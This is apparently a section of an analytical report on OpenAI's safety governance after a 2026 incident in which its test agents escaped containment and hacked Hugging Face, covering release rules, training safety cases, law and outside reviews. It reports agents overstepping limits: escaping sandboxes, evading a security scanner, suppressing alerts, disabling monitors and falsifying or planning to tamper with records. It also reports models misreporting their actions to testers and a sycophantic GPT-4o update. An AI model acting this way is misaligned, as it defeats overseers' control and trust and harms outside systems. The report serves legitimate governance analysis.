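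The outside investigation did not cover what OpenAI's managers did either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out to understand how the agents behaved, and theirs is the best account of that. OpenAI had limited their scope largely to the week of the breach.

Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI had included almost none of its employees' reasoning. The next day, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he added that the company had reflected very little on its decision making and safety culture. He is a persistent critic of the developers, but anyone can check his complaint against OpenAI's postmortem, which lists what responders found on 27 June in some detail but gives their advice in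 one sentence.

A month later, the New York Times published *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). Its reporters had seen emails in which two employees told senior executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The two employees, who spoke anonymously, said that no new protections followed. Others at the company said that Greg Brockman, its president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

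These emails matter because they raised the monitoring problem with people who could act on it. OpenAI's chief scientist has said monitoring was lacking because the company underestimated the model. That may be true, but if the Times has described the emails accurately, executives had also heard that monitoring during tests was inadequate whatever the model's ability. The emails do not show what happened to the team's observation in May or who approved the restart in July.

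In November, five people told Reuters that warnings about security had reached OpenAI's executives and its board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Most of these warnings were about how easily employees or outsiders could get at confidential material. One was more relevant to the breach: the sources said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of every change. OpenAI replied that it regularly reviews the security of such tools. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, has called the company's approach to safety reactive. His criticism is about the company's general habits and does not show who made which decisions in June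 and July.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, may eventually fill the gap. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped in the weeks before the breach, and that it broke its own internal policies. If the state can prove the policy violations, OpenAI failed to follow its rules as well as to communicate. No court had ruled on these allegations when the state filed.

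The complaint also shows how little the state had obtained. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, the office had to describe the company's internal decisions largely without the internal messages that would prove them. The number of incidents is also in dispute. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. These losses of control were not necessarily successful attacks.

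OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done, and that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). "Extensive" is a fair description of the technical report. OpenAI could answer the rest of the criticism by publishing, with names removed if necessary, what the team that noticed the problem in May wrote and to whom, the on-call notes of 27 June, and the approval for the restart.

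### How the three positions fare

Detection worked, as defenders of layered protection can point out. A team noticed the problem in May, an alarm and a good investigation found it in June, and a crash exposed it in July. But each time, people then had to decide whether to stop, and the work went on. Good alarms that all depend on the same kind of human decision are not independent safeguards. The breach was finally exposed by Hugging Face's own security, which OpenAI did not build and cannot count as one of its layers.

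In the earlier illustration of a chain, a warning failed 34% of the time, so three independent warnings would all fail only about 4% of the time (0.34³). That all three failed at OpenAI suggests that either its steps were much less reliable than the illustration assumed or the same thing defeated all three warnings. This inference is loose, since the case is famous only because it ended badly and the July warning did lead to repairs. If the failures did share a cause, it was probably that agents cooperating to escape a test were new, so staff took what they saw for a familiar problem, either a noisy test or a software flaw. Similarly, the 27 student programs failed together because different people made mistakes on the same hard inputs.

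The view that one weak institution weakens the others best explains the events of June and July. Responders knew about the message board, but their leaders did not grasp its significance, and the tests resumed ten days after the responders had found it. It is unclear whether better information would have changed that decision. The people who allowed the restart presumably knew that agents had taken over a service, and they let the tests resume anyway. If they would have done so even with better reporting, the fault lay in their judgement or in the pressure on them.

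Evidence of that pressure comes mainly from the emails in the Times, in which executives gave a release date as the reason not to slow down. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made the same accusation more broadly, blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But the model that did most of the damage had no release date. Deadline pressure could still have contributed, because GPT-5.6 Sol was in the same tests and people used to hurrying may also rush work that is not urgent. Nobody has published evidence, however, that a deadline caused the decision of 27 June or the restart.

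Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked other systems, which supports Pusateri's claim that the problem is general. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research group, told Frenkel and colleagues that it was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI because the company had very bad security and sloppy training. Both can be right, since an industry-wide race could explain why several companies had escapes, and OpenAI's own weaknesses could explain why its agents were involved in more of the known cases than any other developer's.

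### Whether an earlier page would have helped

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already studied the incident closely and used that hindsight to improve how well its reviews found such behaviour, so its monitoring may do worse on the next incident. Hjalmar Wijk of METR found that the AI systems his team used to analyse the agents' records were often swayed by the agents' own reasoning, and he told The Indian Express that they were "very credulous". OpenAI's monitors have a different task, but they are also models that read other models' explanations, so they could be swayed in the same way.

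Even if the page had arrived, it would have given staff less warning than they had already received. The staff who responded on 27 June had two weeks before the breach and understood roughly what the agents were doing, but no rule required them to stop the run. Under OpenAI's new instructions, staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June responders would have had to stop the run under that rule, because their own investigation had shown that the alarm was real.

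The incident of 20 September was an early trial of the new arrangement. Monitoring caught an agent quickly, but staff took more than two hours to stop it. A delay that long would still have left time to protect Hugging Face in July, given a day's notice, but not OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, when agents read the stored secrets less than three hours after the alarm.

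## Does a strict release decision make up for weak control during development?

OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so no release decision could have prevented that damage. Frontier developers wrote their safety policies mainly around public launch. A strict release decision can make up for careless earlier work if the harm would come after launch, because it keeps a dangerous model from the public. But it comes too late to prevent harm a model does while staff are training it, testing it or using it themselves.

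Most companies' unreleased products endanger only their own staff. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the harm an unreleased AI model can do to outsiders to a new aeroplane crashing into people on the ground during a test flight.

Suppose a company develops 100 dangerous models. Twenty do serious harm before release, and a release review stops 90% of the other 80. Eight get through, so 28 models do harm. A perfect review would lower the total to 20. Halving the number that do harm during development, while keeping the imperfect review, would lower it to 19 (10 before release and 9 after). But if only two models in 100 did harm before release, perfecting the review would prevent far more harm. Which improvement is better depends on how much of the harm comes before release, and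 no developer has published the figures needed to work that out.

### Which stages the policies cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, where they apply "irrespective of deployment plans". A model at the High level can therefore go through training before its deployment safeguards are complete.

The framework also sorts models mainly by what they can do, and it sets no threshold for some of the abilities that matter most inside a company. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as "research categories". The company was still working out what dangers these abilities pose and how to test for them. A model that works alone for days and ignores its instructions could cause trouble without crossing any threshold for biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement.

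OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Google DeepMind went further in September 2025, when version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework extended safety cases to some large-scale internal deployments. Anthropic's old pledge to pause covered training as well as deployment, but the company dropped it in February 2026.

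| Document | Training and testing | Internal deployment | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safeguards required at the Critical level | Agents that are a substantial advance | Every frontier model |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Not in its statement of scope | In some cases | Yes |
| OpenAI's training guidelines (September 2026) | Reinforcement learning only | No | No |
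| OpenAI's stage reviews (November 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Tests for early warning | Safety case for large-scale use of models at the machine-learning research threshold | Safety case at a Critical Capability Level |

METR's early comparison of three developers' policies found that all three planned tests during training as well as before and after deployment. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's rule that governance councils review and approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. A model can reach that threshold long before launch. But a test during training protects people during training only if a bad result promptly changes what staff may do with the model.

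### From GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how a release decision can fail even when testers notice a problem. Soon after the update's release on 25 April 2025, users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In a May 2025 post, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had done well on the standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so the testers had no score to set against the good results, and the company released the update.

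Three days after the launch, OpenAI began to withdraw the update. The model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognised as a danger to some people's mental health. One cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI then changed its launch rule so that behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, could block a launch even if the measurements looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement.

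On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model did not stay reliably enough within the scope of its task and its authorisation, and did not communicate well enough to users about the work it had done. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model used outside tools and services without asking permission and misreported its actions to testers.

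Both grounds concern behaviour, the kind of problem OpenAI had not stopped when it released GPT-4o. Jain also described a trade-off. Developers want a model to keep going when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, but a persistent model is also more likely to go beyond what its user allowed.

This is the best available evidence that OpenAI's release decisions are binding. The company gave up a planned launch on the eve of its annual conference for software developers, even though customers would have noticed the model's improvement. But it was under unusual scrutiny. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI also published no scores or pass mark with Jain's statement, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed or whether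 it would have passed if the company had been under less scrutiny.

Shelving the model protected customers, but work on it continued inside the company. Engadget reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, after looking for the root cause and training the model to behave better. This approach is sensible if the staff repairing the model treat it as one with known faults.

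In The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but she mentioned the "extremely high bar" only for models that it ships to users. A lower internal bar would be reasonable for a model in a closed environment, but harder to defend for one that employees use every day, which may have access to the company's source code and internal messages.

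### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

With GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, OpenAI restricted what customers could do instead of withholding the model. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company promised to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test that ability before deployment. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

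Companies in Daybreak, a cybersecurity programme that organisations must apply to join, got access first. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra; Claims Lead Over Claude Fable 5.1*, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, such as building a working demonstration of an attack, and OpenAI plans to gradually relax this restriction for vetted users.

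The Critical rating therefore changed what most customers could do with Astra but delayed the release by a few weeks at most. This is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which allows release once safeguards are adequate. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". But the framework did not list the safeguards that a Critical model needs, so readers had to trust the judgement of OpenAI's leaders.

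OpenAI did have some new evidence about behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the July breach, of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that protect customers, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. Twenty-five days later, it held back Astra's successor partly for failing to stay within scope, so a good result for one version evidently can't replace tests of the next.

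### The long-horizon model that employees were already using

OpenAI had met the same problem months earlier in a model that only a limited number of its employees could use, and whose use it monitored. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes the model, appeared on 20 July, the day responders linked the company's agents to Hugging Face. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had become known in May for disproving a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points.

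In one internal test, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent an hour finding a way out of its closed environment to do so. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions and found a way around a security scanner that blocked it. It openly told its user what it was doing.

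OpenAI's tests before deployment had caught neither kind of behaviour, and the company paused access. Its staff wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. They also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions, since each step can look harmless on its own. When they replayed a few earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to access other employees' computing resources without good reason. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

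The episode supports OpenAI's argument that limited internal use can reveal faults that no fixed set of tests would find. Few people had access, and staff were watching and stopped when they saw a problem. But an unreleased model still acted on the public internet against its instructions, and no release decision helped stop it.

The repaired arrangement also has a weak point, because when the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the alarm is false, and the user is usually the person who wants the work finished. Later events suggest that the monitoring needed more protection as well. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites the state's complaint, which says OpenAI reported in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

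### Whether strict release rules push risk inside

Some critics of release rules worry that strictness at launch makes the earlier stages more dangerous. A company that can't sell its best model can still use it internally, and has a strong reason to, because the model can write code and run experiments for the next one. The longer the company delays release, the longer its most capable model works among sensitive systems while customers, journalists and outside researchers know little about it. Managers might also label a model as research to avoid a review.

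Transformer describes what could go wrong in that period. An employee could misuse a version without the usual restrictions, or outsiders could steal one. A model that helps build its successor could also subtly distort experiments or hide inconvenient results. This matters more as staff hand over more of the work to models. OpenAI disclosed in July that the computing power it uses for writing internal code with AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

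The 2026 cases show that the internal stage is dangerous, but they do not show that strict release rules made it so. OpenAI had no plan to release the main model involved in the July breach, and it was already using the long-horizon model internally when it paused access because of the incidents. There would be evidence of displacement if a model failed its release review and then got wider internal use because of that failure. GPT-6.1 Astra could become such a case, depending on what employees are allowed to do with it during the repair.

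A delay can also lower the total risk. Public release gives far more people access to a model, some of whom will try to misuse it, and the company may not find every copy or consequence afterwards. OpenAI used the time to find and repair faults in the long-horizon model. Critics and defenders of strict release rules can therefore agree that holding a model back is useful only if someone controls it in the meantime.

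### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has responded by moving some decisions earlier. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that OpenAI now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff did smaller runs to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

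The guidelines of 28 September propose a written safety case before a frontier run of reinforcement learning. Engineers usually write safety cases for the use of a finished system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise how AI researchers have borrowed the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop. A safety case holds only for the setting it describes. Evidence that a closed environment will contain a model does little to show that the model is safe once employees connect it to the internet.

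A training safety case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the recommended practices:

- Staff check the training tasks, so that the model does not earn rewards for cheating.
- They measure whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
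- They use versions of the model from partway through training to attack the closed environment and look for gaps.
- They keep records of the agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

Several senior managers then review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head of the research department or a research vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. The managers who run the training should be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

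If OpenAI follows these guidelines, its head of safety will have more formal power over a training run than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release, because one veto would stop the run. The other reviewers lead research and will often want the run to go ahead, so the veto's usefulness depends largely on whether the head of safety can refuse without harming her career. She reports to someone responsible for both research and safety.

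A manager whose performance review and bonus depend on a good safety case has a reason to write an honest one, but also a reason to keep small incidents out of the record. The incentive will work better if managers get credit for reporting problems early.

By November OpenAI had made part of this practice compulsory. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that staff must link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. The Control Room, OpenAI's central system for stopping research jobs, checks whether each job may continue. This makes it harder to start agents without a safety case, but the system can't assess the quality of the argument in it.

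### What OpenAI requires at each stage

OpenAI's account of 18 November describes safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the research stage, the main evidence is whether the closed environment withstands attacks by OpenAI's own models, and how reliably a monitor can spot unsafe behaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. Senior managers review and judge the safety case.

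Internal deployment requires more evidence about the model itself, because employees will give it wider access. At this stage, OpenAI guards mainly against attempts to bypass security, take data or send sensitive information to unauthorised places. It has not said clearly who approves internal deployment, only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions. An employee with an urgent use for a new model would benefit from a lenient reviewer, so OpenAI should name the person who decides.

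The older process under the Preparedness Framework still gives the clearest answer for external deployment. Outside testers may add evidence, as OpenAI promised for Astra.

These reviews would close much of the gap if staff also acted on what they saw between reviews. The run of 20 September shows why that is uncertain. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as staff had expected it to. They were then unsure whether it should have stopped, and eventually shut it down by hand. Under one of the new guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, but this would not have helped in September because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's separate 30-minute rule for unresolved alarms fits the case better.

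### Legal duties before release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers some internal use of AI models. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before extensive internal use. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of this risk every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The public receives less information, because the law requires a published report on a model only when the developer makes it available to others.

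The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A breach like the one at Hugging Face can be serious and still fall well short of that threshold. This may be why California's attorney general turned to older law. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state is suing under consumer protection and public nuisance law, and wants the court to ensure that OpenAI tests and develops its models safely. If the state wins, a developer could face court orders about its development work even if it plans no release. Florida's attorney general went further, petitioning a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget.

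The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models that a company places on the European market, and largely exempts research, testing and development before that. Its preamble also excludes models used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. Developers that signed the accompanying Code of Practice agreed to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. This helps with models that are headed for customers, but most of the duties may not apply to a research model that will never leave the company. OpenAI (2026) said in its governance framework, published in May, that some of its internal practices went beyond current legal requirements. That is plausible, at least for the research stage, and it means OpenAI could drop those practices without breaking the law.

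On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive and president proposed a standard that would apply whether or not a model is released. Developers would have to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. To get past the first level, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. The proposal would measure ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which staff can calculate during training. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements in reasoning. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

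### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Developers could help settle much of this question by publishing how many incidents occurred at each stage and how much the model was used there. Raw counts would be misleading, because a released model does far more work than one in a laboratory, and staff watch some stages more closely than others. If serious incidents were much rarer per hour of agent work before release than after, and few of the earlier ones affected outsiders, it would make sense to give strict release decisions most of the credit and funding. The July breach makes that pattern unlikely for cyber ability, but it could still hold for harms such as GPT-4o's flattery, which became obvious only when very many people used the model.

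OpenAI could disclose when staff first saw GPT-6.1 Astra exceed its authority and what they let it do between then and 28 September. If they restricted it at once, the earlier checks were working and the release decision only confirmed them. If the model kept wide access until the launch review, OpenAI was protecting its customers better than it protected itself and others on the internet.

The outside assessments OpenAI arranged in November should also help, especially Apollo Research's. Under the terms Zvi reproduces, Apollo has four months to test several claims, including that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and that the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. A finding that the monitors miss such reasoning would be a strong reason not to rely on the release decision, since employees would by then have been using the models for months.

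The most convincing evidence that checks during development are binding would be a veto of an important training run for a model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The record would have to show that the head of safety refused to approve the run, that the research managers wanted to continue, and that the run did not go ahead until they had fixed the problem.

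## Can outside reviewers make up for weakness inside?

Even if OpenAI's head of safety vetoed a training run, the company would still be checking itself. Outside reviewers have a different employer, so the developer's launch dates matter less to them and its executives cannot dictate their conclusions. But they rely on the developer for access to its models, records and staff, and how much internal weakness they can make up for depends largely on the terms of that access.

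### Four jobs for an outsider

People use "outside review" for four quite different jobs, each of which needs different access.

| Kind of review | What the reviewer asks | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | What can this model do, and how does it behave? | The model, including versions that rarely refuse requests, its written reasoning, and enough time and computing power |
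| Review of methods | Would the company's own tests find a danger? | Test designs, data, transcripts, and the thresholds for judging results |
| Incident investigation | What happened, and why? | Complete logs, the staff involved, and freedom to follow evidence beyond the dates first agreed |
| Audit of an organisation | Does the company keep its own rules, and do its controls work? | Decision records, internal messages, incident files and private interviews |

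Developers have mostly invited outsiders to examine models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to the company's safety claims. An auditor of the organisation would instead start from the company's rules, and might ask why staff let a test continue after an alarm. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking governance, organisational controls or compliance with the published safety frameworks.

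Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers can examine 30% of the places where a serious fault might be, recognise 80% of the faults there, and get the company to correct 90% of those they recognise. Their reviews would then fix about 22% of all serious faults (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9). Recognising every fault there would raise this to 27%, while doubling their access would raise it to 43%.

If the company's own institutions have weakened until they miss half of all faults, such a review lowers the share of faults that nobody corrects from 50% to about 39%. This assumes that the reviewers' findings are independent of the company's. To lower the share to 10%, the reviewers would have to correct 80% of what the company missed. Outside review on narrow terms is therefore useful alongside working institutions but is a poor replacement for them.

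### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. A company cannot withdraw such a model after release, so the tests before release matter more than usual. OpenAI's staff trained versions of it for harmful uses, to see whether an attacker could raise it to the High level in biology or cybersecurity. METR reviewed the methods of those experiments under a nondisclosure agreement.

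OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would help bring out dangerous abilities or add tests, and were feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. It gave METR a draft of its paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests on an earlier model. Its researchers also answered questions. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

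METR made 17 recommendations, which went to the researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR's own table adds up to eight, plus one it considered partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. OpenAI was much readier to improve its existing experiments than to add new ones:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
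| Better ways to bring out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests and benchmarks | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Requests for other information | 3 | 1 |

The review improved OpenAI's evidence. METR asked for further checks on one biology test, and OpenAI reported that an earlier version had overestimated performance. Staff corrected the test and reran all the models. METR considered six of the recommendations urgent, and OpenAI carried out five of them.

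The sixth was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which OpenAI met only in part. OpenAI first replied that it judged all the evidence together, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had set them. METR could therefore help improve the measurement but could not check the thresholds used to judge the results.

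OpenAI also reviewed METR's text before publication. METR kept its conclusions but removed a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The edit was small but concerned the same unanswered request about thresholds. Readers who cannot compare drafts are less likely to notice if a company changed its explanation after getting its results.

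### A survey of four developers

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covers 44 incidents and four companies. FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative*, a brief notice that gets METR's full name wrong, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gives February as the start of the pilot behind the report. The pilot examined the risk from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies, a risk that release reviews often miss.

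An outsider who works with several developers can notice a pattern that each developer would take for a problem of its own, so a survey of this kind is one of the few ways to look for an industry-wide cause. The count of 44 is harder to interpret. It averages 11 per company, but it can't be converted to a rate without knowing how much work the agents did. OpenAI alone later told California of more than 80 losses of control during testing. The two figures may use different definitions and cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much an outside count can depend on what companies record and share.

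### Six days at OpenAI after the breach

OpenAI invited three outside reviewers to investigate the July breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, was working for METR under contract. They planned a single two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July. After they questioned how staff had put the datasets together, OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. It invited them again for 15 and 16 August to give them a more complete set of transcripts. They spent six days on site in all.

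OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its systems, its handling of the investigation and its planned repairs. The tests restarted on 7 July, within the agreed dates, but Wijk and colleagues were to explain what the agents did, so their work could not show which manager had approved the restart.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators except the scope and terms of their work. Their private report to the company included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so they paraphrased some of the others. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis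 and tone.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used roughly $400,000 worth. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too many to read, so they used the credits to have AI agents do much of the analysis. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's later admission that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. Outside reviewers can be independent of a company's managers and still rely on its models and on records that other models have altered.

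The investigators wrote in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They said this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. Any reviewer who needs a developer's invitation to investigate the next incident has the same problem, even if unpaid.

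Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, called the result "not exactly a complete study", citing the six days and the reliance on AI agents. Wijk and colleagues reply that OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions and provided broader data when they pointed out gaps. They consider the investigation an excellent precedent.

The criticism is right about the scope, but it doesn't show that the conclusions were lenient. The investigators publicly reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had researched how to tamper with their own records, both unflattering findings for OpenAI. They were apparently free to judge what they saw, but OpenAI decided what they would examine and excluded its own handling of the incident.

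### OpenAI's embedded assessments, rule by rule

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan to give outside assessors access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, along with protocols for how they would work. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

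OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope before work starts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six whose work includes examining whether models try to undermine their successors' alignment or controls. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo gets relevant code and data, reinforcement learning results and model versions from partway through training, but only for the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

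METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. Transluce gets six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which is otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's decisions, which makes it harder for OpenAI to refuse without a good reason.

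Transluce takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take a concern directly to the committee, which will receive its complete, unredacted findings. This improves on the usual arrangement, in which directors learn about safety mainly from the executives they oversee. The committee would still have to read the findings critically and act on them.

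The rules for interviews are more restrictive. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI approves the choices and can decline to confirm what the employees say. An assessor may therefore hear about a problem but lack the evidence to report it.

Staff may also be afraid to talk. Zvi writes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the METR investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. He does not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could deter others. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already promised the auditors far more.

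OpenAI's protocols also include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between a checker and the company it checks. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for conflicts, security and confidentiality. This screening is useful, but it also lets OpenAI reject an assessor it finds troublesome. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides workspace and equipment.

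Goodfire is in a more awkward position because it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Zvi compares to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but helping a company improve a model is different from judging whether the company is safe.

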